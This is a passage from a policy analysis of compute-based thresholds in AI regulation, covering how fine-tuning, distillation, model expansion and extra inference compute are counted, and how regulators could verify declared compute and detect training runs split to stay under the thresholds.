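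Under that inference, the first company would be responsible for training that it didn't carry out and may not know about, since the Act doesn't require the second company to tell it anything. Orrick advises providers to write reporting duties, audit rights and limits on fine-tuning into their licences. This is difficult for an open-weight model, because a provider that restricts modification too much can lose the Act's exemptions for open-source models. The Commission could still designate the modified model as having systemic risk if it learned of the model and found it capable enough.

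If the second company had used 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP, it would have crossed the one-third line and become a provider. The total would be 1.21 × 10^25 FLOP, so it should notify the Commission. The guidelines' passage on modified models with systemic risk covers only base models that already have that status, but the ordinary threshold should apply to the new provider as it does to any other. The additional 2 × 10^23 FLOP would cost only about $140,000 at Heim and Koessler's prices, so a company near the line would find it easy to stay below.

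If the second company can't be expected to know the original model's compute and can't estimate it, the guidelines replace the relative threshold with a fixed one. The fixed threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP otherwise. The original model in the example doesn't have systemic risk, so the threshold would fall from 3 × 10^24 to about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The same 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP of training would then be nearly 90 times the threshold, and the second company would be a provider. This should rarely happen with an open-weight model, because outsiders can usually estimate its compute.

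Orrick notes that the guidelines also don't say whether a company must add up repeated modifications. Two additions of 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP would each fall below the threshold, but together they would come to almost two-thirds of the original model's compute. The firm recommends keeping a running total, given the emphasis elsewhere on a model's lifecycle and on cumulative compute. That is also the better rule, because otherwise a company could stay under the threshold by splitting any amount of training into small enough modifications.

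A chain of companies would be harder to regulate. If each company measures its addition against the latest version, three companies that each add slightly less than a third could together more than double the original compute without any of them becoming a provider. If "the original model" means the first one in the chain, the later companies can add less before they become providers, but the rule still applies to each company's share separately.

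### When a small firm inherits a large total

The simple remedy would be to add the compute used to train the original model to the compute used to modify it, and compare the total with 10^25 FLOP. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a lobbying submission from the 2025 consultation, says the Commission's draft guidelines included this test and requests its removal. The section on modified models in the final guidelines omits it.

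The objection was that the sum can put heavy duties on a company that added very little of the compute. Suppose a small medical software firm takes an open-weight model trained with 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP and fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10^23 to improve its answers about prescriptions. The firm has added 2 per cent, for perhaps $140,000 of rented computing, but the total is now 1.01 × 10^25. Under the sum test, the firm could have to take on all the extra duties for systemic risk, even though someone else did nearly all the training.

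The submission adds that such a test could discourage small safety improvements to models just below the threshold, and that the modifying company may not know the original total, because providers were going to disclose that figure to the authorities, not to their customers. The companies making these arguments have an interest in lighter rules, but the arguments are hard to dismiss. Pistillo and Villalobos counted more than 80,000 fine-tuned or modified versions of Meta's Llama models on the website Hugging Face at the end of 2024. A regulator could not examine them all and would gain little by trying.

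SB 53 counts only the compute a developer has itself used, which may let sister companies escape regulation by splitting training between them. The same requirement protects small firms. A business that fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model isn't a frontier developer, because it hasn't itself used more than 10^26 operations. If California deleted the requirement, it would close the gap for corporate groups but also make thousands of fine-tuners into frontier developers. Adding only affiliates' compute to a developer's total would avoid this, because a small firm has no corporate tie to the company whose model it downloads.

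### Counting only large additions

Pistillo and Villalobos suggest a compromise for the American threshold: fine-tuning would count towards the total only when it exceeds 15 per cent of the compute used to train the original model, whether in one run or in several added together. This is meant to separate ordinary fine-tuning from what they call disguised retraining. They also recommend that developers report when they pass the 15 per cent mark.

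The figure of 15 per cent comes from the Chinchilla experiments. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that the loss in those experiments had a standard deviation of about 1 per cent, so an improvement must be about 2 per cent before one can be 95 per cent sure that it is real. They take loss to be proportional to C^−0.15, where C is training compute. The increase in compute needed to reduce loss to 98 per cent of its former value is then:

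0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

That is 14.4 per cent more compute, which they round up to 15.

The calculation depends heavily on the exponent. With the exponent of 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues found, a 2 per cent improvement would take 50 per cent more compute:

0.98^(−1/0.05) ≈ 1.50

The exponent of 0.15 probably comes from the law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their results. But in that law the exponent applies only to the part of the loss that more training can remove, and total loss falls more slowly. The evidence therefore doesn't support 15 per cent as the point where an improvement becomes detectable, and the true figure is probably higher. The evidence also doesn't cover fine-tuning directly, because the Chinchilla models were all trained from scratch.

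Pistillo and Villalobos mention a method that greatly improved performance on practical tasks with only 0.1 to 1 per cent of the pre-training compute. Any compute minimum low enough to cover that method would also cover nearly everyone else.

Even so, 15 per cent is a workable cutoff. It would cover the three runs of 4 × 10^25 FLOP, because the second run alone uses as much compute as the first. It would also cover the post-training of a model like DeepSeek-R1, which took about a fifth of the total compute. It would spare small firms at the American threshold, since Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 15 per cent of a 10^26 FLOP run costs more than $15 million.

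The exemption is unnecessary for a developer's own models, though. Pistillo and Villalobos want it partly because regulators couldn't track so many fine-tuned models, but a developer can easily keep a running total of the compute it uses. The exemption would also let a company train a model with 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP and add another 14 per cent without counting it, bringing the real total to 1.13 × 10^26. SB 53's rule of counting everything the developer adds is better for these models.

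A minimum is more useful when the second company is unrelated to the first. The EU could add the two amounts of compute, as in the draft, but make the second company responsible only if its own compute was above 15 per cent of the original amount. For a base model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the table shows whether the second company would have to notify the Commission under this combination and under each of the other two tests.

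| Compute added (FLOP) | Share of the original | Total (FLOP) | One-third rule | Sum of both | Sum, if the addition exceeds 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^23 | 6% | 9.5 × 10^24 | No | No | No |
| 1.1 × 10^24 | 12% | 1.01 × 10^25 | No | Yes | No |
| 2.9 × 10^24 | 32% | 1.19 × 10^25 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3.1 × 10^24 | 34% | 1.21 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The combined test covers the hard case and leaves out the company that adds 12 per cent, but it has two drawbacks. Adding 15 per cent to this base would take 1.35 × 10^24 FLOP, or about $950,000 of rented chips, which a medium-sized company could afford even though it may have no experience of assessing Union-wide risks. The modifying company would also need to know the original total. The Commission could require providers to disclose at least a range for it, or tell a modifying company the figure in confidence.

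### Telling avoidance from ordinary work

Seferis and Fist define compute structuring by its purpose of avoiding regulation. That purpose is hard to judge from training records because developers normally train in stages and may return to an old model when they get better data or more chips.

Three runs of 4 × 10^25 FLOP could be a way around a per-run limit or three yearly updates of a product, and the hardware would do the same work in both cases. A regulator who had to prove intent would need the company's plans and internal messages, and a careful company might leave few of either. An aggregation rule avoids this problem because the total is the same whatever the reason for the split.

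Adding runs together also counts the old compute of companies that aren't trying to evade the threshold. A company that added 2 × 10^25 FLOP to the same weights every year would pass 10^26 in the sixth year. If the largest runs kept growing 4.4-fold a year, by then they would be more than 1,600 times larger than when the company started, and its model would probably be far behind the best. The EU would let the company argue that its model was no longer among the most advanced. California would still count it as a frontier model, because SB 53 sets no time limit on the runs it adds together.

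## Gaining capability without adding counted training compute

Adding up the compute from every training run misses capability that comes from something other than a model's own training. A developer can train a model on the output of a stronger one, build a larger model around a smaller one it has already trained, or let the finished model use more compute on each question. Developers routinely use all these methods to save money or improve their products, so the problem for lawmakers is more about defining what to count than about preventing misconduct.

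Pistillo and Villalobos estimate how much training compute each method saves and propose a legal fix for each. They acknowledge that the estimates come from experiments that weren't designed to measure this. Many of the models in those experiments were also tiny by today's standards.

### Learning from a trained model

In distillation, a "student" model trains either on text that a "teacher" model generated or on the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token, which carry more information than the text alone. Either way, the student benefits from what the teacher learned in its own training, which usually used much more compute.

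The European Commission leaves the teacher's training out of the student's total but counts the operations the teacher uses to generate private training data. If the teacher is ten times larger and generates all the student's training text, generating each token adds 20 operations per student parameter to the six used in training, for a total of 26. The EU's rule therefore recovers some of the missing compute when a developer distils heavily from its own model.

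Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and similar methods can cut training compute up to about tenfold. For distillation, they rely mostly on how much smaller students are than their teachers:

- TinyBERT is 7.5 times smaller than BERT, an early Google language model, and DistilBERT is 40 per cent smaller.
- Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that learned from ChatGPT and GPT-4, took about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute.
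- MiniMA took a fiftieth of the compute of its teacher, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

The tenfold estimate assumes that a smaller model is equally capable, which it may not be. For distillation, they show only one direct comparison of compute at equal performance, and it gives a smaller saving. In data from MiniLLM, a 2023 experiment, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 per cent less compute, a factor of 2.5.

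The other evidence comes from reinforcement-learning agents, not language models. In "kickstarting", a new agent learns partly from trained ones. In a 2018 experiment, an agent with several expert teachers matched one trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps, and eventually exceeded its final performance by 42 per cent. The step count excludes the compute used to run the teachers. A related method, "reincarnation", reuses an earlier agent to train its successor. It cut the compute needed to match the earlier agent by a factor of 10 to 15, but the compute needed to surpass it by a factor of only two to five. If language models behave similarly, distillation is much better for catching up with a leading model than for overtaking it.

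### Counting the teacher

Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that a law could cover every student whose teacher is above the threshold. This would cover a company that trains a very large teacher, keeps it private and sells only the student. In *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, Harned describes how this tactic might work under the AI Act if the company never markets or uses the teacher in the EU. He adds that the tactic may fail because the Act also lets regulators classify a model by its measured capabilities.

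The gap is smaller in California and New York, where training the teacher already makes the company a frontier developer. If the company's revenue is high enough, it must also summarize the risks of using the teacher internally and send those summaries to the state. But the student isn't a frontier model unless its own compute total passes 10^26 FLOP, so the company can release a student below that threshold without publishing a report.

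However, covering every student would go too far. It would include a hobbyist's model with a few million parameters if the training data came from a frontier model. The student's developer also often can't find out the teacher's training compute, because it bought the teacher's answers from another company.

Adding the teacher's compute to the student's total is also difficult because, as Erben and colleagues point out, nobody can reliably measure how much the teacher's training improved the data it produced. A teacher trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP might generate 1 per cent of a student's data. Counting all of the teacher's compute would put the student above every current threshold, and there is no accepted way to work out a fair share.

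Pistillo and Villalobos also suggest lowering the threshold tenfold for models that reuse others, to 10^25 FLOP in the United States and 10^24 in the EU. This is equivalent to multiplying the student's total by ten. They thought regulators could manage the lower threshold because fewer than 40 organisations had trained a model above 10^24 FLOP by the end of 2024. But they note that a team of six built Orca, so the number of developers could grow quickly.

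A tenfold multiplier is too large if the MiniLLM result is typical. A student trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP would count as 1.1 × 10^26, although it might only match an ordinary model trained with 2.8 × 10^25. The rule would also need a cutoff for how much teacher-written data makes a model a student. If the cutoff were 10 per cent, a developer could avoid the multiplier by using 9 per cent.

### New York's deleted clause

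Under a bill New York's legislature passed in 2025, as the National Law Review describes it, a model distilled from a frontier model was itself a frontier model if its compute cost more than $5 million. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, a fourteenth of the main threshold. The definition also covered models distilled from that distilled model, if their compute cost more than $5 million too.

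The clause wouldn't have burdened small firms, because the duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. A large company would have had to treat its distilled model as a frontier model, but an independent firm that distilled the same teacher model for $6 million would have had no duties.

The final RAISE Act has no distillation test. The text published by the New York State Senate repeals and replaces the original article, and Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the amendment removed the test. The new definition doesn't mention teacher models. Someone could still argue that the computing power used to train a student model includes its teacher's training, but a court would probably reject this because the legislature removed the distillation language.

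Restoring the clause would be reasonable, but its wording needs work. According to JD Supra, the original law defined distillation as using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. A student model as large as its teacher would fall outside that definition. Someone would also have to test both models to decide whether their capabilities were similar, and a compute threshold is supposed to avoid such tests at this stage. The web also contains a good deal of text written by AI models, so a developer using web data could train on a frontier model's output without knowing it.

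### Enlarging a trained model

Model expansion adds parameters to a trained model. The developer either derives the new parameters from existing ones or sets them separately, then trains the larger model. Because part of it already works, the larger model learns faster than one trained from scratch.

Pistillo and Villalobos put the compute saving at 20 to 76 per cent, depending on the method. At the low end, one method saved 22.5 per cent on GPT2-Medium, a language model from 2019. The method with the highest saving cut 76.4 per cent on DeiT-B, an image classifier, 59.9 per cent on a small GPT-style language model, and 39.2 per cent on BERT-Base, which has about 110 million parameters.

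These savings would cut a 10^26 FLOP training run to between 2.4 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the American and Korean thresholds but above the EU's. The largest saving is only about a factor of four, roughly how much the largest training runs grow each year.

Much of the saving may disappear if the law also counts the compute used to train the smaller model. One method cut the compute needed to train BERT-Base by 44.7 per cent by starting from a model half its size. If the smaller model had trained on the same amount of data, it would have taken half as much compute as training BERT-Base from scratch, bringing the total for both stages to about 105 per cent of training from scratch. In another experiment, the smaller model took only 1 per cent of the total compute and the enlarged model still needed about half as much as usual, so a saving is possible even when both are counted.

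The Commission counts the compute used to train any weights a developer reuses. SB 53 probably does the same for a developer's own models, since expansion is a material modification. The efficiency gain itself remains uncounted. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest correcting for it by halving the threshold for expanded models, or cutting it to a fifth to be cautious.

A single reduction in the threshold would fit few models well because the savings vary so much. Suppose a developer saves 20 per cent by expanding an existing model and trains the expanded model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP. That model matches an ordinary one trained with 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the 10^26 threshold, but a threshold halved to 5 × 10^25 would still cover it. A better rule would count all the compute behind the reused weights. It would treat the remaining saving like any other gain in algorithmic efficiency, which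 regulators can allow for when they review the threshold.

### More compute for each answer

The other methods reduce the compute needed for training. A developer can also train a smaller model and use more compute each time someone runs it. The model can write a longer chain of reasoning, or attempt a question many times and have another program pick the best answer.

Pistillo and Villalobos start from the amount of inference compute a model would normally use. Under the rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter, training compute is 120N^2, where N is the number of parameters. Generating one token takes about 2N operations:

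C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N^2

Inference compute per token = 2N = 2 × √(C/120)

Inference compute per token therefore grows with the square root of training compute. A model trained with 100 times more compute uses ten times more compute per token at inference.

A developer can cut training compute by an estimated two orders of magnitude, a factor of about 100, by using two to three orders of magnitude more inference compute. Further inference usually brings little improvement, except in mathematics and coding, where five to six orders of magnitude more inference compute can replace three to four orders of magnitude of training compute. In these fields a program can often check answers automatically, so one correct attempt among thousands is useful.

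The table applies the general rate to a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. It assumes 1,000-token answers and uses Heim and Koessler's price for rented chips.

| | Larger model | Smaller model with extra inference |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^26 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| Parameters | 913 billion | 91 billion |
| Training tokens | 18 trillion | 1.8 trillion |
| Chip cost of training | $70 million | $700,000 |
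| Inference compute per answer | 1.8 × 10^15 FLOP | 1.8 × 10^16 to 1.8 × 10^17 FLOP |
| Chip cost per answer | About 0.13 cents | 1.3 to 13 cents |

The smaller model is well below every threshold now in law. Each of its answers costs 10 to 100 times as much as one from the larger model. Actual costs are probably higher for both models, because chips usually run less efficiently when generating text than in training.

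The developer pays the extra cost of running the model if it sells subscriptions at a fixed price, while customers pay it if the developer charges by the token. If the developer releases the weights, anyone who downloads the model pays for their own chips, and the developer keeps the entire saving on training.

The extra inference would use up the $69 million saved on training after between 550 million and 6 billion answers. A popular service giving ten million answers a day would reach that point in about two to 20 months. Pistillo and Villalobos accept that the cost may make this route unattractive to developers.

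The cost matters much less to someone who needs only a few very good answers. A thousand answers would cost between $13 and $130. For mathematics or coding, replacing three to four orders of magnitude of training compute would make one answer cost about $4 to $13. A person looking for a flaw in a widely used program might be willing to pay that.

### What the exchange rates rest on

Pistillo and Villalobos take the exchange rates between training and inference compute from a 2023 analysis that Villalobos and Atkinson wrote for Epoch AI. They illustrate these rates with experiments that sampled many answers and kept the best. On a mathematics test, ten times as many samples improved results as much as five times the training compute. On a coding test, a thousand times as much inference compute improved results more than a hundredfold increase in training compute did.

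These rates predate today's reasoning models. Pistillo and Villalobos mention OpenAI's o1, the first such model, only as a sign that inference could become more important.

Newer work also suggests that developers can get by with less pre-training. Epoch AI estimates a tenfold reduction for models like GPT-5, but this figure combines the effects of new post-training and longer answers, so it can't simply replace the older exchange rate. Reinforcement learning counts as training under the law, so some of the compute that replaces pre-training is still counted, but the compute used to produce longer answers is not.

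Ansari (September 2026) gives the example of a capability that would normally take 10^26 FLOP of training but needs only 10^24 with enough inference. This is the same exchange of inference compute for training compute as in the table, but he gives no measurement to support it.

Several models can also work together on an answer. Harned describes an experiment in which six openly available language models, each seeing the others' answers, beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated test of how well models respond to instructions. He notes that each was trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, but outside estimates put GPT-4 below that threshold too, so the result doesn't show that a group of small models can match one trained above it. A rule that counted the group's combined training compute would also be hard to enforce, since users can combine unrelated models.

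### Thresholds on inference

No compute threshold now in law counts inference. Ansari compares the AI Act, the revoked US executive order and the UK's non-statutory code of practice, and finds that all three attach duties to training compute but not to inference. The American state laws and South Korea's, which he doesn't cover, also count only training compute. Some duties on models above the threshold, such as reporting safety incidents, concern how people use them, but a developer avoids those too if it stays below the threshold by relying on heavy inference.

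Pistillo and Villalobos propose converting extra inference compute into an equivalent amount of training compute. If a developer gives a model trained with 10^24 FLOP a thousand times more inference compute than normal, the law would treat the model as if it had been trained with 10^26 FLOP, two orders of magnitude more. They miscount in their example, describing an increase from 10^11 to 10^15 as three orders of magnitude instead of four.

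The larger problem is that the rule measures inference per request but sets the normal amount for this model at about 10^11 FLOP, roughly what it needs for a single token. An ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens takes more than a thousand times that. Read literally, the rule would treat the model as having crossed 10^26 FLOP the first time it wrote a few paragraphs.

A workable version would compare a model's answers with a standard length, which the regulator would have to choose for each kind of task. The regulator would also need different conversion rates for coding and general questions, though many models do both. The baseline fits badly when developers train small models for an unusually long time. By the square-root rule, a model with DeepSeek-R1's training compute would have about 166 billion parameters, but R1 uses only 37 billion for each token. R1 could therefore generate more than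 four times as many tokens as that larger model before reaching its supposed normal level.

Erben and colleagues would count inference toward developers' thresholds only when it forms part of training, because the companies and people who use a model decide how much to spend on the rest. This reasoning makes sense for open-weight models but is less convincing for a company that runs its own model and sets the maximum effort customers can buy. That company knows the maximum before release and could report it, even if the law never converted it into training FLOP.

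Regulators could also put duties on the service that runs the model. Ansari rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring, checking or restricting inference, and finds that companies already use the underlying technology for 15 of them, though this doesn't mean the mechanisms would work as regulation. He rates none of the 20 as adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself, and users can remove an open-weight model's built-in safeguards by fine-tuning it.

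Customers are also harder to identify for inference than for training. A large training run is one long job for one customer, while an inference service handles huge numbers of small requests, many of them sent by software. Someone could spread a compute-heavy task across several accounts. Checking individual requests would intrude on users' privacy far more than recording how many chips a company rented. These are serious objections to a general inference threshold, which also wouldn't cover people who run open-weight models on their own hardware.

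### Whether training compute still sets the limit

Defenders of thresholds reply that these methods need a well-trained model. Erben and colleagues write that less training compute "fundamentally constrains" what a model can do. A distilled student needs a capable teacher, which someone first had to train. Extra inference helps only if the model can sometimes find a good answer. Developers have also tended to use what they save through better methods to train larger models.

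Some of the study's evidence supports this. Language models once needed about 34 billion parameters to score 80 per cent on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Specialised fine-tuning raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model from 45 to 68 per cent with about 2 per cent more compute, and a 125-million-parameter model reached 63 per cent. But Erben and colleagues report that such small models seem to lack the flexibility to reason across many subjects. They cite recent research suggesting that this flexibility improves markedly at around 1.6 billion parameters.

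Broad reasoning may well require a minimum amount of training, but that minimum is far below the legal thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Training a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, about a seventieth of the EU's threshold.

GPT-5 is more direct evidence against relying on the 10^26 threshold, since it was among the best models of its time and probably fell below it. There is less evidence against the EU's 10^25 threshold. DeepSeek-R1 gained a lot from post-training while staying below that threshold, but Erben and colleagues caution that this single case may not represent reasoning abilities in general.

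A developer also cannot count on combining all the savings. If they multiplied, tenfold from distillation, twofold from expansion and a hundredfold from inference would reduce 10^26 FLOP to 5 × 10^22. But the experiments behind these figures tested the methods separately, on different models and tasks. For example, a student model that has already learned its teacher's best answers may gain less from extra attempts.

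The reply is strongest for a regulator who wants to see new general abilities when they first appear. Developers of leading models can add extra inference to a very large training run, and the teacher models that others copy are likely to be among these leading models. The reply is much weaker for a regulator who wants to cover every model with a particular dangerous skill. Extra inference replaces the most training compute in coding, where a program can test each attempt, and a small model with enough inference might find a working attack on a computer system without being good at much else.

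## Checking declared compute and finding split or undeclared runs

Compute thresholds work only if regulators can find out how much compute developers have used. Regulators must check the totals developers declare and look for undeclared training runs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper for the research organisation RAND, treats these as separate tasks. It also divides the search for undeclared runs in two, because an inspector must account for all the work in known data centres and rule out hidden ones.

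The two tasks need different evidence. Detailed records might confirm one model's total without revealing whether its developer trained another model somewhere else.

### Checking a declared total

In the EU, a provider that notifies the Commission about a model must include evidence that training has crossed or will cross 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues note that providers of smaller general-purpose models must also document compute, training time and energy use, and that the Commission can request these documents.

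The easiest check compares an estimate of training compute based on the hardware with one based on the model's design. Erben and colleagues say honest estimates can differ by up to a factor of two, and would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. Suppose the model's design gives 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the chip records give 1.5 × 10^25. The estimates differ by less than a factor of two, but the EU's threshold of 10^25 lies between them. The regulator would have to ask for the inputs, such as chip-hours and training tokens, to find out why the estimates differ.

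Energy use allows a third estimate. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts. At 40 per cent of its peak speed, 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours, or up to 4.9 gigawatt-hours before cooling and other equipment. A developer that declared 5 × 10^24 FLOP but used 15 gigawatt-hours on the run would need to explain the discrepancy. This estimate is rough too, because a chip's power use doesn't rise in proportion to the work it does.

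All these figures come from the developer. Comparing them makes careless under-reporting easy to spot, but a developer willing to falsify its records could make the figures match. Erben and colleagues say that to rule this out, the regulator, or someone it trusts, would need access to the hardware.

A regulator can also compare a model's performance with its declared compute. Scaling laws predict performance from compute, so the regulator can use them in reverse to estimate how much compute a model probably took. This estimate requires no confidential information and is possible even if the developer has declared nothing.

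Benchmark scores provide only a weak check on declared compute. Epoch AI's estimates from them were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and training methods keep improving. If a developer declares 4 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that performs like a two-year-old one trained with 3.6 × 10^25, the developer may have under-reported by a factor of nine. But if efficiency triples every year, an honest developer would need only the declared amount to match the older model. The mismatch is a reason to ask questions but shouldn't count as proof of under-reporting.

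### What cloud providers can confirm

Many developers rent their chips from cloud providers, which therefore have records of how much each developer used. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that these providers secure models against theft, keep records, verify what customers declare, and cut off customers who break the rules.

A cloud provider can estimate a customer's compute from billing records, which Heim and colleagues consider very hard for the customer to falsify. The provider can also measure how busy the chips were, how much data moved between them and how much power they drew.

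Either way, the result is only an upper limit on the compute used for any one model, because the customer may have used it on dozens of experiments or on running finished models. A bill for the whole Moshi project would overstate the compute used for the released models at least 25-fold. Cloud records can therefore show that a customer rented too little compute to cross a threshold, but they can't by themselves show that a customer crossed it.

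To narrow this down, the provider has to determine what the chips were doing. A large training run keeps many thousands of chips steadily busy and exchanges data among them in regular patterns. Researchers have built programs that use such features to classify AI workloads with about 95 per cent accuracy. Heim and colleagues warn that these tests were smaller and more uniform than real cloud use, and that even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high.

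Suppose a provider handles 1,000 large workloads in a year, ten of which are training runs that matter to the regulator. If the program catches all ten but misclassifies 5 per cent of the other 990, it produces about 50 false alarms, and roughly five out of six flags are wrong. Heim and colleagues therefore propose that the provider ask customers what they are running and follow up doubtful cases before reporting anyone.

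The EU also faces a jurisdiction problem. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that about 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would need foreign governments' help to make many cloud providers report. They suggest a voluntary version in which a developer asks its cloud provider to confirm the developer's total compute. Dishonest developers could easily decline to do this, though it would still be useful to honest ones.

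### Accounting for a whole data centre

It is harder for a developer to prove that it *hasn't* trained a model above a threshold, because it must account for everything its chips did. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a developer could do this by listing every workload in its data centres, proving that none contributed to a run above the threshold, and showing that the listed operations add up to the data centres' full capacity.

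The margin for error shrinks as data centres grow. In a year, 10,000 H100s at 40 per cent of peak speed perform about 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP. To rule out a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP, the developer would have to account for all but 8 per cent of that compute. With 100,000 chips, it would have to account for all but 0.8 per cent. Since typical chip performance ranges from 30 to 50 per cent of peak, estimates from chip-hours alone are far too imprecise.

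Researchers have proposed ways to check the individual entries. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that data centres keep a register of workloads, and that a second data centre, trusted by both sides, rerun parts of them to confirm that they took place as declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all traffic in and out of a data centre as timestamped hashes, codes that reveal nothing about the content. The developer could later be required to show that its declared work matches the hashes. The paper does not address hidden chips.

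Baker and colleagues find that security features in chips, and monitoring devices attached to them, could eventually check declared work reliably. But engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of these tools, and without much more progress, a determined state could probably evade them. Baker and colleagues focus mainly on treaties between rival states. A domestic regulator that can demand documents and fine companies may not need such strong proof.

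### Identifying customers and registering clusters

A regulator can start looking for undeclared runs by identifying the people and places capable of them. A know-your-customer rule requires cloud providers to identify anyone who rents large amounts of computing power, including a company's real owners. Banks do the same to detect money laundering. Heim and colleagues think this is practical for AI because few customers rent enough chips to train a leading model, so a provider can examine each one closely.

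The United States came close to adopting such a rule. Executive Order 14110 called for American cloud providers to identify foreign customers and report any that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The Commerce Department proposed the details in early 2024. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have given providers a similar duty for any customer renting enough compute to train a covered model.

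The federal proposal would have affected many cloud customers besides large AI developers. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, objected in *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy* (2024) that cloud providers would have to demand documents from their American users to establish which users were foreign. Providers would also have to give the government details such as email addresses and card numbers, which a federal privacy law forbids them to disclose without a subpoena or similar legal process. A rule limited to very large customers would avoid much of the document collection but would still conflict with the privacy law.

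A register of large clusters tracks the hardware instead. The executive order required companies to report any cluster with a theoretical peak speed above 10^20 operations per second and connections between its machines faster than 100 gigabits per second. Heim and colleagues note that this would miss some clusters capable of training leading models. A cluster with a third of that peak speed, running at 40 per cent of its peak, could perform 10^26 operations in about 90 days. A register meant to find every run of that size would need a much lower limit.

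*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the draft ban discussed earlier, would require anyone with more computing capacity than 16 H100s to keep the chips in a monitored facility. At 40 per cent of peak, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the 10^24 FLOP at which the draft bans training, so the limit protects the ban fairly well. It protects the lower monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP less well, because the same chips could reach it in 18 days.

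Regulators can learn a good deal without a mandatory register. Erben and colleagues suggest using companies' announcements (Meta has said it was acquiring 350,000 H100s), asking chip sellers to disclose large sales, and looking for unexplained facilities with satellite images or energy data. They would reserve more intrusive methods for companies that regulators already suspect of persistent false reporting.

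Employees may know about a false compute total or an undeclared run before anyone else. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, because they need no new technology. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A large training run needs many engineers, which helps, but some may believe the run is legal or never see the total compute.

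### What the law now requires

Few of these checks are compulsory. The European Commission can demand a developer's figures, but the AI Act doesn't make cloud providers confirm them. The American duty to report large clusters ended when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that, according to Malaysia's trade minister, data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. These disclosures could become the basis for a register.

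| Check | What it can reveal | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing hardware, design and energy estimates | Large errors in a declared total | EU providers must document the figures and supply them on request |
| Inferring compute from performance | Models that seem too capable for their declared total | No duty |
| Confirmation by a cloud provider | An upper limit on a customer's compute | No duty |
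| Know-your-customer checks | Who has access to large amounts of compute | Required under a US export rule, for certain foreign customers |
| Register of large clusters | Where a large run could take place | US duty ended in January 2025; Malaysia plans disclosure |
| Whistleblower protection | False totals and undeclared runs | EU directive covers breaches of the AI Act; California's SB 53 protects some employees |

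The export rule is the most substantial of the American measures. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) says that it took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim rule, with comments open until 18 January 2027. A supplier needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it has reason to know that the centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries.

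The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. An H100 has a total of 15,824, so the limit is about 760 H100s. At 40 per cent of peak speed, that many chips would take a little over a year to perform 10^25 FLOP.

Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the know-your-customer part, which requires suppliers to ask whether a foreign data centre's customers belong to the restricted group and to treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule covers affiliates whose ultimate parent is in a restricted country, and customers that train models on behalf of such companies. The rule totals computing power across linked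 data centres, so spreading the work over several sites doesn't avoid the limit.

These are sensible ways to deal with split work. But the rule limits computing capacity, not the total used for a model, and it doesn't check an American developer's figures. Its legal basis may also be open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the agency behind it had previously advised that export rules didn't cover providing computing capacity as a service. The agency had also supported a bill to extend its powers, apparently because it thought it needed one.

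### How Seferis and Fist would detect split runs

A regulator may have good records of every workload and still miss a large run, because each part looks too small to matter. Seferis and Fist propose a way to put the parts back together. It rests on five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud providers can run training at the scale of the leading models.
- Providers can record each workload's chips, duration, network traffic and energy use without looking at the customer's code or data.
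- Providers know who their customers are.
- Providers share information about large workloads with one another or with a central regulator. They could use customer identifiers instead of names.
- A developer wants its model within about 18 months. If detection forces it to take three years or more, Seferis and Fist consider the method "effectively safe", because the leading models will have moved on.

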